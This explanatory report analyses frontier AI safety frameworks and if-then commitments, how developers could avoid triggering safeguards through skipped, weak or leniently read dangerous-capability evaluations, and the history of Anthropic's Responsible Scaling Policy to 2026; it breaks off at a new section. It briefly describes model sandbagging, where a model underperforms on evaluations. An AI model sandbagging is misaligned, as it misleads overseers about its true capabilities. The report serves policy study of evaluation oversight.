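# Avoiding dangerous-capability evaluations that would trigger safety commitments

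## How if-then safety commitments work and how a developer can avoid triggering them

Companies that train the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, such as designing a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. These tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, measure whether a model can do the dangerous thing, regardless of whether it normally would. Since 2023, many of these companies have tied promises to the results. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer promises to put certain safeguards in place before it uses, releases or further develops the model, and to wait if the safeguards are not ready. This kind of promise is called an if-then commitment, and the document that collects a company's commitments is called its safety framework.

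In most cases the company that makes the promise also designs the test, runs it and decides what the result means. Because safeguards cost money and take time, the developer has some reason to want a low score, and it has a good deal of control over whether it gets one. It could use that control to comply formally with its promise without ever finding out whether its model meets the condition that would require safeguards.

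Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company defined levels of capability, matched safeguards to each, and committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research centre GovAI. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. Sixteen companies agreed to publish something similar at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, counts twelve published frameworks by December 2025. The frameworks started out voluntary, but according to GovAI they have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Developers also revise them often. OpenAI was rewriting its own in August 2026, according to The Next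 Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

### From a threat to a safeguard

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explained them in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, using chemical and biological weapons as his example. The biological case alone illustrates every step.

An if-then commitment begins with a threat, such as an AI model helping someone make a biological weapon. Only a small share of people know how to make one, and very few of them would want to. But an expert might be able to coach a novice remotely by answering questions and looking at photographs of the work in progress. If a model could do the same, anyone with access to it could get that help.

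The developer then has to decide how much coaching ability counts as dangerous. That level is the capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. He pictures a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The model crosses the threshold if its advice gives that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Companies have mostly used vaguer language. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set the threshold at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and deploy such weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets it at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021.

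Nobody should run the experiment that would settle whether a model can help novices build a weapon. Researchers would have to give one group of novices a laboratory and the model, give a control group only the laboratory, and compare how many in each group produced a weapon. A developer can approximate this with a harmless organism that poses similar difficulties, but such trials are slow and expensive. Most evaluations are much simpler. Karnofsky describes sets of biology or chemistry questions that are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser. A high score does not prove that the model could coach anyone, but it removes the developer's main reason for saying that it could not. A careful developer therefore leaves a safety margin by acting on a score well below the one at which it thinks the danger begins.

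Someone must then decide whether the evidence shows that the model has reached the threshold. A rule-out is a developer's claim that the evidence shows it has not. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, staff wrote up the findings in a Capability Report, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees both.

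If the model is found to have crossed the line, the "then" half applies. Karnofsky would let the developer deploy the model only if a determined person would reliably fail to extract the advice, and store its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get them. A developer that can't meet these conditions shouldn't deploy the model or even keep it. OpenAI's policy has two tiers. A model at the "High" biology level needs security controls and protection against misuse before outside release. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

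Mistakes in the test affect every step that follows, and the largest source of mistakes is elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its full ability. The same model can score very differently depending on how the tester words the prompts, how many attempts the model gets and whether it can run code or search the web. Fine-tuning, a short course of further training, can raise the score again. Developers also train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, so a public model may decline the questions in a bioweapons test and score near zero even though it could answer most of them. Testers therefore use a helpful-only model, a version trained without refusals.

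The better frameworks contain promises on this point. In 2025, Anthropic committed to assuming that outsiders might steal the weights or find a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its rules), and therefore to testing without the training that produces refusals. OpenAI, in a passage that METR reproduces, commits to testing a version with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals" and treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". That view is right, but it means that a developer who rules out a dangerous capability is also guessing how far the model's true ability exceeds what the test showed.

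### What comes after the "if"

The wording of the condition determines whether a developer can keep its promise by not testing the model. Some conditions refer to what the model is capable of. Karnofsky's general formula is "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." OpenAI similarly writes "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold until" safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A developer that releases a model above the threshold without the required safeguards has broken a capability-triggered promise, even if it never ran a test and didn't know the model had the capability.

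Other conditions, including several in the frameworks that METR collected, depend on what the developer has concluded. Amazon's safeguards apply upon "determining that an Amazon model has reached a Critical Capability Threshold". Google DeepMind sets terms for a model "for which the risk assessment indicates" that it has reached one of the company's critical levels. Meta will stop development if a model "is assessed to have reached the critical risk threshold" and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, but the wording doesn't specify who does the assessing. These duties begin only after a determination, so a developer can keep its promise to the letter by not checking whether a model has reached the threshold.

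Most of the documents mix the two wordings, so the companies can't be sorted into two camps on this basis. Amazon also commits not to deploy models "that exceed specified risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards", and doesn't mention determining whether they do. Anthropic's 2025 policy opened with a pledge about "models capable of causing catastrophic harm" and later switched to "In any scenario where we determine that a model requires ASL-3 Required Safeguards" (ASL-3 was its name for the stricter set of protections). OpenAI's framework has a section on threshold determinations, so its safeguards also depend on people finding that a model has the capability. In Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold for automated research includes the words "We will consider this threshold to be met if we determine".

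A commitment can be triggered by a model's capability or by the developer's determination that the model has that capability. The difference probably matters little before release, because nobody acts on a capability that nobody has found. It matters after release if outsiders show, say six months later, that the model was over the capability threshold all along. If the capability itself was the trigger, they have shown that the developer broke its commitment, whereas under the other wording they have shown only that the developer was mistaken or never checked.

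Most developers also promise separately to run tests. METR found commitments on the timing or frequency of evaluations in nine of the twelve frameworks. A company that ran no tests would usually break that promise, whether or not the if-then clause was triggered, so the protection depends in large part on how good a test the developer has promised.

A third kind of wording restricts a developer that hasn't tested its model adequately. Anthropic committed in 2025 to showing that a new and notably stronger model was far enough below each threshold. If it could not, it said, "we will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", so skipping the test would trigger the safeguards. Magic, a smaller company that builds coding models, similarly promised in its framework that if its models passed a set score on a public coding benchmark before it had adequate dangerous-capability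 evaluations, it would stop further development until it had them. G42, a firm in the United Arab Emirates, set one default that favors the developer instead. In the text that METR quotes, G42 presumes that a model is below the threshold if it scores lower on public benchmarks than another company's model that evaluators have already cleared.

### Three routes around the promise

A developer that wants to avoid the safeguards without openly breaking its commitment can skip or delay the test, run a weak test, or interpret an unclear result leniently.

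Skipping an evaluation is easier than it sounds, because every workable framework exempts some models. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a full assessment only when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. It defined this as either a fourfold gain in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Google DeepMind assesses the first outside release of a new model, and later versions if they have "meaningful new capabilities". Such exemptions are sensible because they spare developers a months-long biology trial for every minor update. But they also require someone to judge whether a model is different enough to need the test before seeing any results.

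Delaying a test has a similar effect. If the test finishes after launch, the public has access to an unprotected model in the meantime. Even an unreleased model is dangerous if thieves can copy its weights, so METR also wants tests during development.

A weak test is harder to spot. A developer can get a low score by testing the public version of the model, which refuses harmful requests, or by allowing only one attempt and no tools. This is called under-elicitation, and it can look like full compliance from outside because the developer still has a dated test and a score. The frameworks differ in how well they protect against it. Microsoft promises to scale its elicitation effort to the resources of the attackers it worries about. Google DeepMind writes that it will "seek to equip the model with appropriate scaffolding", meaning software that lets a model use tools and work through a task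 in steps. METR found no elicitation commitment in five of the twelve frameworks.

A developer can read results leniently even when the test itself is sound. Results often land in the middle, and words like "significantly" and "meaningful" leave plenty of room for interpretation. Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds as offering "important flexibility" while the science is young. That is a fair point, but the same flexibility also permits lenient readings. A common way to discount a high score is to suspect that the model memorised similar questions from its training data. Karnofsky lists this as a real difficulty with evaluations, along with the opposite difficulty that a low score may reflect poor elicitation. A developer that investigates every high score for memorisation and accepts every low one biases its conclusions, even if each check is legitimate.

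In 2024, Karnofsky raised the problem of ensuring that a developer runs the tests correctly and interprets the results reasonably, which he treats as separate from designing the commitment. He proposes involving boards of directors at first, then outside auditors and eventually regulators, because he does not expect voluntary promises alone to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities.

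A model can also lower its own score by sandbagging, which OpenAI defines as responding to evaluations "in a way that significantly diverges from performance under real conditions". In this case, the developer may be the one misled. The low score looks the same whether the developer or the model caused it, which makes the cause hard to identify afterwards. OpenAI plans to find elicitation methods that overcome the sandbagging, or else to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. A developer that has good reason to suspect sandbagging and does neither is itself running a weak test.

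### Avoidance, haste and wishful judgement

A developer can take any of these routes without bad intent. Suppose a developer runs its biology test once, without tools, on the Thursday before a Monday launch. Someone may have chosen the thin test because a thorough one might have delayed the launch, which would be deliberate avoidance. But the model may simply have been finished late, so the team used the days it had. Or nobody there may have known how to elicit more of the model's capabilities, which is quite believable in a field that Karnofsky describes as very young. The team may also have believed in good faith that the test was adequate, and believed it more readily because the answer was welcome. Such motivated reasoning is probably the hardest explanation to rule out, because the people doing it sincerely believe what they say.

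Readers cannot tell from a published score whether a weak evaluation resulted from lack of skill, haste, motivated reasoning or deliberate avoidance. Internal messages might show the reason, as might a comparison with the developer's other work. If a company spends weeks tuning its model for a coding benchmark it wants to advertise, but only an afternoon on the test that could trigger a pause, it does not lack the skill. It may still have been short of time, but it chose which work to rush. Honest mistakes should sometimes overstate a model's danger, so a run of mistakes that all favour release points to either motivated reasoning or deliberate avoidance, though it doesn't show which.

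### What the incentive looks like in numbers

Safeguards can slow a developer down and add to its computing costs. According to The Next Web, a new monitoring system that OpenAI requires for its most capable training runs adds roughly 20% in computing costs. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company's new safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

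An invented example shows what such costs do to the decision to test. All the numbers are made up. The chance *p* that a new model is above the threshold is 0.3. If the developer finds that it is, the safeguards cost *C* = 100. If the developer releases a dangerous model unprotected, it expects to lose *h* = 40 itself, through lawsuits, for example. A good test costs 5 and always catches a dangerous model. A weak test costs 1 and catches one dangerous model in five. Neither test raises false alarms. The expected costs to the developer are:

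- good test: 5 + 0.3 × 100 = 35
- no test: 0.3 × 40 = 12
- weak test: 1 + 0.3 × (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 40) = 16.6

A developer that cared only about these costs would not test. If a test costs *t* and catches a share *d* of dangerous models, the expected cost is *t* + *ph* + *pd*(*C* − *h*). As long as safeguards cost more than the developer's own loss from an unprotected release (*C* > *h*), better detection raises this total, so even a free and perfect test would leave the developer worse off.

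The table shows how the figures move when one feature of the example changes.

| | Starting case | Fine of 10 for not testing | Safeguards cost 20 | Untested models must have safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 12 | 22 | 12 | 100 |
| Weak test | 16.6 | 16.6 | 11.8 | 16.6 |
| Good test | 35 | 35 | 11 | 35 |

With the fine, the developer runs the weak test because it is now the cheapest choice. A fine can make the good test cheapest only if it exceeds 23 and also applies to weak tests, which requires someone who can tell a weak test from a good one. Treating untested models as dangerous, as Anthropic did in 2025, makes skipping the test by far the worst option. The weak test is still the cheapest unless the reviewer refuses to accept its result as evidence that the model is not dangerous. Its cost then rises to 101, and the good test becomes the cheapest.

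Lowering the cost of safeguards can make the good test the developer's better option even without an inspector. With these numbers, that happens once the cost falls below about 23, and at a cost of 20 the good test is slightly better. Raising the developer's own loss from an unprotected release has the same effect, but that loss would have to rise from 40 to about 117.

The incentive to avoid testing is strongest for the models that most need it, because a developer saves more by not testing when it already suspects the model is over the threshold. In the starting case, it saves 23. If it thinks the model is 90% likely to be over the threshold, not testing costs 36 and a good test costs 95, so it saves 59.

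The example's largest omission is harm to everyone else. If each unprotected release of a dangerous model also cost the public 200, the total expected cost of not testing would be 0.3 × 240 = 72, about twice that of the good test, but the developer would bear only 12 of that. The example also ignores reputation. A company may lose customers and staff if outsiders catch it running a weak test. The people in charge might also rather pay 100 than help someone start an epidemic, which amounts to a much larger *h*. Real tests raise false alarms, which makes testing less attractive, but engineers can also use a thorough result to decide which protections to build.

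Nobody outside the companies knows how large these omitted terms are, but there is some evidence that they can outweigh the rest. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model to reach its Critical level in cybersecurity, which brought stronger safeguards. A developer that minimised only the costs in the table would have had little reason to make that finding, although a security incident in July had already drawn attention to what OpenAI's models could do.

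## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since September 2023 and has published reasons for most of the changes. Its models came close to two thresholds in that time, one for help with biological and chemical weapons and one for automated AI research. The company treated only the first as crossed. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause. The official who led the rewrite argued that such a promise puts a developer under pressure not to find that its model is dangerous.

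### Three linked numbers in version 1.0

In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely following the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but posed no real risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of deliberate catastrophe above what search engines and textbooks already allowed, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs of self-replication. The promise to pause covered both training and releases.

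Anthropic had to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning, better prompts and tools. The tests had to leave a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model that passed should still need about six times its effective compute to become dangerous. Because the next test was due at four times, a model that only just passed would still be short of the danger level by a factor of 1.5 when Anthropic tested again. A model counted as ASL-3 if extra training and tooling worth less than 1% of its total training cost could bring out the dangerous ability, so testers had to look for what someone could add cheaply.

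The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) implies that the board also had to approve the evaluations in advance. These rules left less to judgement than any that replaced them. They also assumed that someone could estimate how much more compute it would take to make a model dangerous, and Anthropic soon found that it couldn't make that estimate.

### Four lapses and a looser schedule

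Version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways in which it had fallen short of version 1.0, which it disclosed with the new version:

- It finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy evaluation without updating the policy, which the old text could be read as requiring.
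- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques. The examples it gives are best-of-N, where the model gets several attempts and the tester keeps the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, where the model reasons in writing before it answers.
- It had not designed the evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It said that the delay had given its teams time to improve their elicitation, and that the new autonomy tasks were a better measure than the old ones. It thought rough predictions would be good enough for the buffer while capabilities were rising smoothly.

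The three days probably made no difference. Leaving out the elicitation techniques is more serious, because they are well known and easy to use, and omitting them can only lower scores. Anthropic had recorded the gaps in an internal report and believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. But the disclosure gives no scores from a rerun with those techniques, so a reader can't tell how much the model's ability had been understated. Still, Anthropic found these lapses in its own review and published them, which one would not expect from a developer trying to hide weak tests.

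Most of the remedies loosened the rule. Anthropic extended the three-month interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to test often rather than well. It dropped the sixfold buffer and the 1% figure, and required testers to match the effort of realistic attackers and to forecast informally how much further training and elicitation would raise the scores. According to the changelog, the science of evaluations was too immature for a precise buffer. That is plausible, but the fourfold testing interval remained, so no fixed number now guaranteed that a model would stay below the threshold until its next test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) left that judgment to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who could allow a smaller increase between tests if a model was just below the threshold.

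Version 2.0 also removed one trigger for the ASL-3 safeguards. Under version 1.0, early self-replication ability would have required them. Version 2.0 made that ability a checkpoint that led only to more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic now thought the ability didn't call for ASL-3 protection.

Version 2.0 was stricter in one respect. Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, rather than merely show that it had passed a fixed set of tests. In the 2025 text, the case had to identify the most likely threats, provide strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and show that researchers with an attacker's resources couldn't draw those skills out. Without an adequate case, the stricter safeguards applied by default. Before releasing a model, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to share their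 decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

### ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4

Because of that default, Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to its new model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model could significantly help a novice make a chemical or biological weapon, but it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. It judged that Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, was still below the threshold and left that model under the ASL-2 standard. In a footnote to its 2025 policy, Anthropic had warned that there might be a long period in which models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but it still could not rule the risk out.

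The decision counts against the idea that a developer will always read an unclear result in its own favour, since Anthropic took on a substantial burden without proof that it had to. For the public version of the model, the main safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller models that screen questions and answers and block dangerous ones. Holden Karnofsky had by then joined Anthropic to work on the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his personal views, Karnofsky (2026) describes how staff across the company had to build the classifiers into production systems, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and get cloud partners to run the same protections. He doubts that Anthropic would have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without the policy.

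However, Anthropic (2026) says in its announcement of version 3.0 that the ASL-3 safeguards came at a reasonable cost to the company's operations. A finding is easiest for a developer to make when the developer can afford the safeguards it triggers, as the worked cost example in the previous section would predict.

Anthropic also narrowed the safeguards in the same month, when version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025, removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. These are employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic argues in the changelog that the biological threat comes from many people getting an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. That argument seems sound for biology, but time was probably a factor as well. Karnofsky recalls that some colleagues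 had understood the goal to include stopping such employees, and he thinks this would have been unrealistic in the time the company ended up having. So a developer can also make crossing a threshold less burdensome by redefining the safeguards it requires.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic describes the position it had reached in biology as a "zone of ambiguity." Its models passed most of the quick tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high either. The original plan had assumed that it would be clear when a model reached a threshold, and that Anthropic could then use this to persuade governments and competitors to act. With such uncertain evidence, Anthropic could justify adding safeguards to its own models but had a weak case for asking anyone else to do so.

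Slower and more realistic experiments were supposed to settle the matter. Hong and colleagues reported one in 2026, a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work that resembles steps in producing a virus. Some could use AI models, and the rest had only the internet. The main outcome was completing the core sequence of tasks. About four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with about five without it (6.6%).

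The trial found no sign that AI helped on that measure, but so few people in either group succeeded that it can't rule out a substantial effect. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with anything from AI lowering the success rate by nine percentage points to raising it by six, and a six-point rise would nearly double the rate. The participants also used models from mid-2025, which Anthropic had already replaced with stronger ones.

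It is not certain that Anthropic means this trial. Anthropic says it supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" with ambiguous results, and complains that such studies take so long that stronger models are out before they finish. In a post published the same day in February 2026, Karnofsky mentions a well-resourced randomised controlled trial with results still to come. Hong's trial fits both descriptions, but neither post names the researchers or gives figures that would confirm the match.

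Karnofsky concludes that more than nine months of effort after the ASL-3 decision had produced no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that would come early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to persuade the world. When evidence is this ambiguous, a developer can reach a convenient conclusion even from good tests.

### Ruling out automated AI research

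The threshold for AI research gave Anthropic that kind of latitude. From March 2025, the policy divided it into two levels. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company would then need ASL-3 security and an affirmative case that identified the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. The higher level, AI R&D-5, was the ability to dramatically increase the rate at which AI improves.

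Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic could rule out both by showing that a model couldn't independently do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Once models could do such work, Anthropic had to assess directly whether they could replace a junior researcher, and there was no good test for that.

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. According to the model's system card, Opus 4.6 had reached the ceiling of most automated evaluations, and Anthropic based its finding mainly on a staff survey. None of the 16 employees surveyed thought better software and tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

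People who use the model every day and know the job are well placed to answer that question, but 16 is a small group. Even if they were a random sample, getting no yes answers would be compatible with about one employee in six believing the answer was yes. They also worked for the company that would bear the consequences of a yes. Anthropic conceded at the time that confidently ruling out this threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

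Anthropic did much of what the threshold would have required without declaring it crossed. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. Such a report resembles the affirmative case, which was the main new duty at AI R&D-4 because ASL-3 security was already in place. Declaring the threshold crossed would therefore have added a fairly small direct burden, and a wish to avoid that burden is a weak explanation for the finding. The declaration would also have added an indirect burden, because the policy would then have required Anthropic to show that the model was far enough from AI R&D-5, where the safeguards were much harder to meet.

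Anthropic had treated the biology threshold as crossed because it doubted it could rule that out, but it ruled out the AI research threshold despite admitting to growing doubts. The two decisions are consistent if Anthropic had a stronger case for ruling out the AI research threshold. Outsiders have little to check this with beyond the company's account of its own staff's opinions.

### The case for version 3.0

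Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks after publishing the sabotage report. Karnofsky, who led the drafting and had pushed for the change since February 2025, gives the fullest argument for it. The incentive to avoid a finding is central to that argument.

Karnofsky starts from the next thresholds, AI R&D-5 and the second weapons threshold, CBRN-4. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability that models would cross one of them within two years. CBRN-4 concerned substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The policy had never defined the matching safeguards in detail, but people generally understood them to include protecting model weights against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no way to do that in two years without pausing AI development, potentially for years, or restricting it heavily enough to have a similar effect. Anthropic cites a report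 in which the research organisation RAND judged the highest of its security standards, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, to be "currently not possible".

Finding that a model had crossed either line could therefore have severely damaged the company. Karnofsky thinks it would also have achieved little for the public, because the evidence of danger would probably have been ambiguous, so a pause by Anthropic alone would have looked like a false alarm, and less careful competitors would have carried on. Under those conditions he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

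This evidence is unusually direct because Karnofsky was inside the process and says he felt the pressure himself. He was also the main advocate of the change, and the existence of such pressure was one of his reasons for it. His account supports only a claim about incentives, since he denies that the pressure altered any finding. That denial deserves some weight, though it can't rule out motivated reasoning on his part.

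In its announcement, Anthropic instead emphasizes the zone of ambiguity, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements at the higher levels that one company could hardly meet alone. Anthropic considered defining the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards to make compliance easy, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

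Version 1.0 had taken the opposite position on competitors. A footnote excluded other companies' language models from the baseline for measuring risk, to avoid a "race to the bottom". Under this rule, even if those models posed a catastrophic risk, it was not acceptable for Anthropic's models to do so.

GovAI largely accepts the case for the change and applies the point about incentives to the old policy's escape clause. Version 2 had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. GovAI argues that if Anthropic had kept the promise to pause and then used that clause, it would have had a reason to claim that its model added little to the existing risk, even when that was untrue. GovAI therefore prefers that a company openly drop a promise it wouldn't keep. GovAI's first reaction to the change was negative, but its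 view improved as it looked at the details.

### Roadmaps, risk reports and outside review

Version 3.0 keeps a few firm commitments, chiefly to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic moved the more demanding measures, including security against state attackers, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it will try to advance but does not promise to follow on its own. It will still delay development in two situations, but only after it concludes that it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the new threshold for automated AI research. The first situation is when Anthropic has a clear lead over competitors, and the second is when all the relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments that it can't yet match.

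Three new instruments serve the purpose of the old thresholds. One is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on. Early goals included research projects on unprecedented levels of information security and better records of its own AI development. Karnofsky argues that ambitious but achievable goals motivate a company better than impossible ones, and cites the work on jailbreaks as evidence. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to try not to weaken them simply because it has failed to meet them.

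The second instrument is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers all public models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risk, and the report must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic judges industry-wide risk to be high but continues because its own contribution is small, it must explain that reasoning and get the report approved by both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Karnofsky expects staff to find it easier to write honestly when a conclusion doesn't automatically halt the company. Under the old rules, he writes, they would constantly have had to argue that models were below the thresholds or that the safeguards were adequate.

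The third is outside review. Under version 3.1, reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a report with almost nothing removed and can publish their disagreements. Anthropic must complete a review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information needed to judge the risk. Karnofsky attributes the late start to a lack of suitable organisations. He says a reviewer would have great influence over the company's reputation, and many candidates have social ties to its staff or might hope for donations from them. He concedes that the requirement should ideally have begun somewhat earlier. Anthropic says it is running pilots and aims to have reports reviewed before it has to.

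### Removing the incentive by removing the commitment

Critics of version 3.0 can accept everything Karnofsky writes about pressure and still object to his remedy, because it encourages honest findings by reducing their consequences. GovAI thinks dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. It also thinks a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that a report defending a release despite finding the risk unacceptable would not cause the same alarm. GovAI notes that Anthropic still sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports.

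In a complaint about trust, a commenter on Karnofsky's post recalls more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees described the policy as binding and encouraged outsiders to hold the company to its thresholds. The commenter had predicted that Anthropic would change its ASL-4 security requirement before it had to meet it, and reports that employees dismissed this prediction, which proved largely correct. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but points out that the policy always allowed revisions.

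Karnofsky answers the main objection by arguing that the lost protection was never real. He does not believe that any frontier company would pause for a significant time because of a voluntary policy, so he sees little harm in admitting it. GovAI partly agrees, since it already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If they are right, Anthropic gave up a promise with little force in version 3.0 in return for more candid reports. But the ASL-3 episode shows that the old commitment did have force when its demands were achievable, and Karnofsky himself presents it that way. Anthropic could have kept binding commitments that were similarly achievable. GovAI suggests a few, such as minimum staffing for safety goals and board approval before the release of models above a certain capability. Anthropic could also have kept the burdensome trigger and let someone outside the company decide when a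 model had reached it. It recommends something close to this for the whole industry, with third parties judging developers' safety arguments, but it would not bind itself to such a system alone.

### Moving thresholds after February 2026

Under version 3, a finding that a model is highly capable can still lead to mandatory outside review and, if Anthropic is ahead, a delay. The wording of that threshold therefore matters, and Anthropic has changed it twice since February.

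| Version | What counts as reaching the AI-research threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Lower level: fully automating an entry-level researcher's work. Higher level: dramatically speeding up AI improvement |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation and could lead to further acceleration |
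| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.1, but the pace must also be double the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much, and further acceleration must seem likely |

Version 3.0 removed the lower level, and with it the question that Anthropic had found so hard to answer for Opus 4.6. Version 3.1 clarified that doubling the pace of progress does not mean doubling researchers' productivity, which would be easier to reach. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Double the pace would mean two such years of progress in one, or an 81-fold gain. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) added a second comparison, with the fastest rate of progress over at least three generations of models. A high trigger may well be appropriate for measures meant for an extreme situation, but it also means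 that the company can automate much of its research before the policy requires an outside review. Version 3.2 partly offsets this by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request such a review and approve the choice of reviewer.

Anthropic also changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Under the February text, a model would cross it by significantly helping threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic revised the wording on 26 May 2026, in version 3.3, to track the threat more closely. In the July text, the model must be able to stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit. The new wording lowers the required damage to a level comparable to COVID-19 but requires a much more specific kind of help.

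In June 2026, two weeks after the May revision, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, but judged that the model had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold. The first statement sounds close to the February wording, but Mythos 5 might not have crossed the older threshold either, because that threshold also required damage far beyond COVID-19. Anthropic may also have had good reasons to change a definition that fitted the threat badly. The finding mattered less than it would have a year earlier. Under version 3, if a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic must extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses and send policymakers recommendations for detecting such threats. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 safeguards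 at the comparable level.

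## OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss and the problem of weak elicitation

Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, but it gave no figure for how much this had lowered the scores. In other tests, researchers have found that weak elicitation lowers scores by anywhere from a few percentage points to almost the whole scale. A low score therefore means little without knowing how hard the tester tried to get a high one. In August 2025, OpenAI tried unusually hard to get high scores from a model called gpt-oss before releasing it, and it published an account of the attempt.

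### What moves a test score

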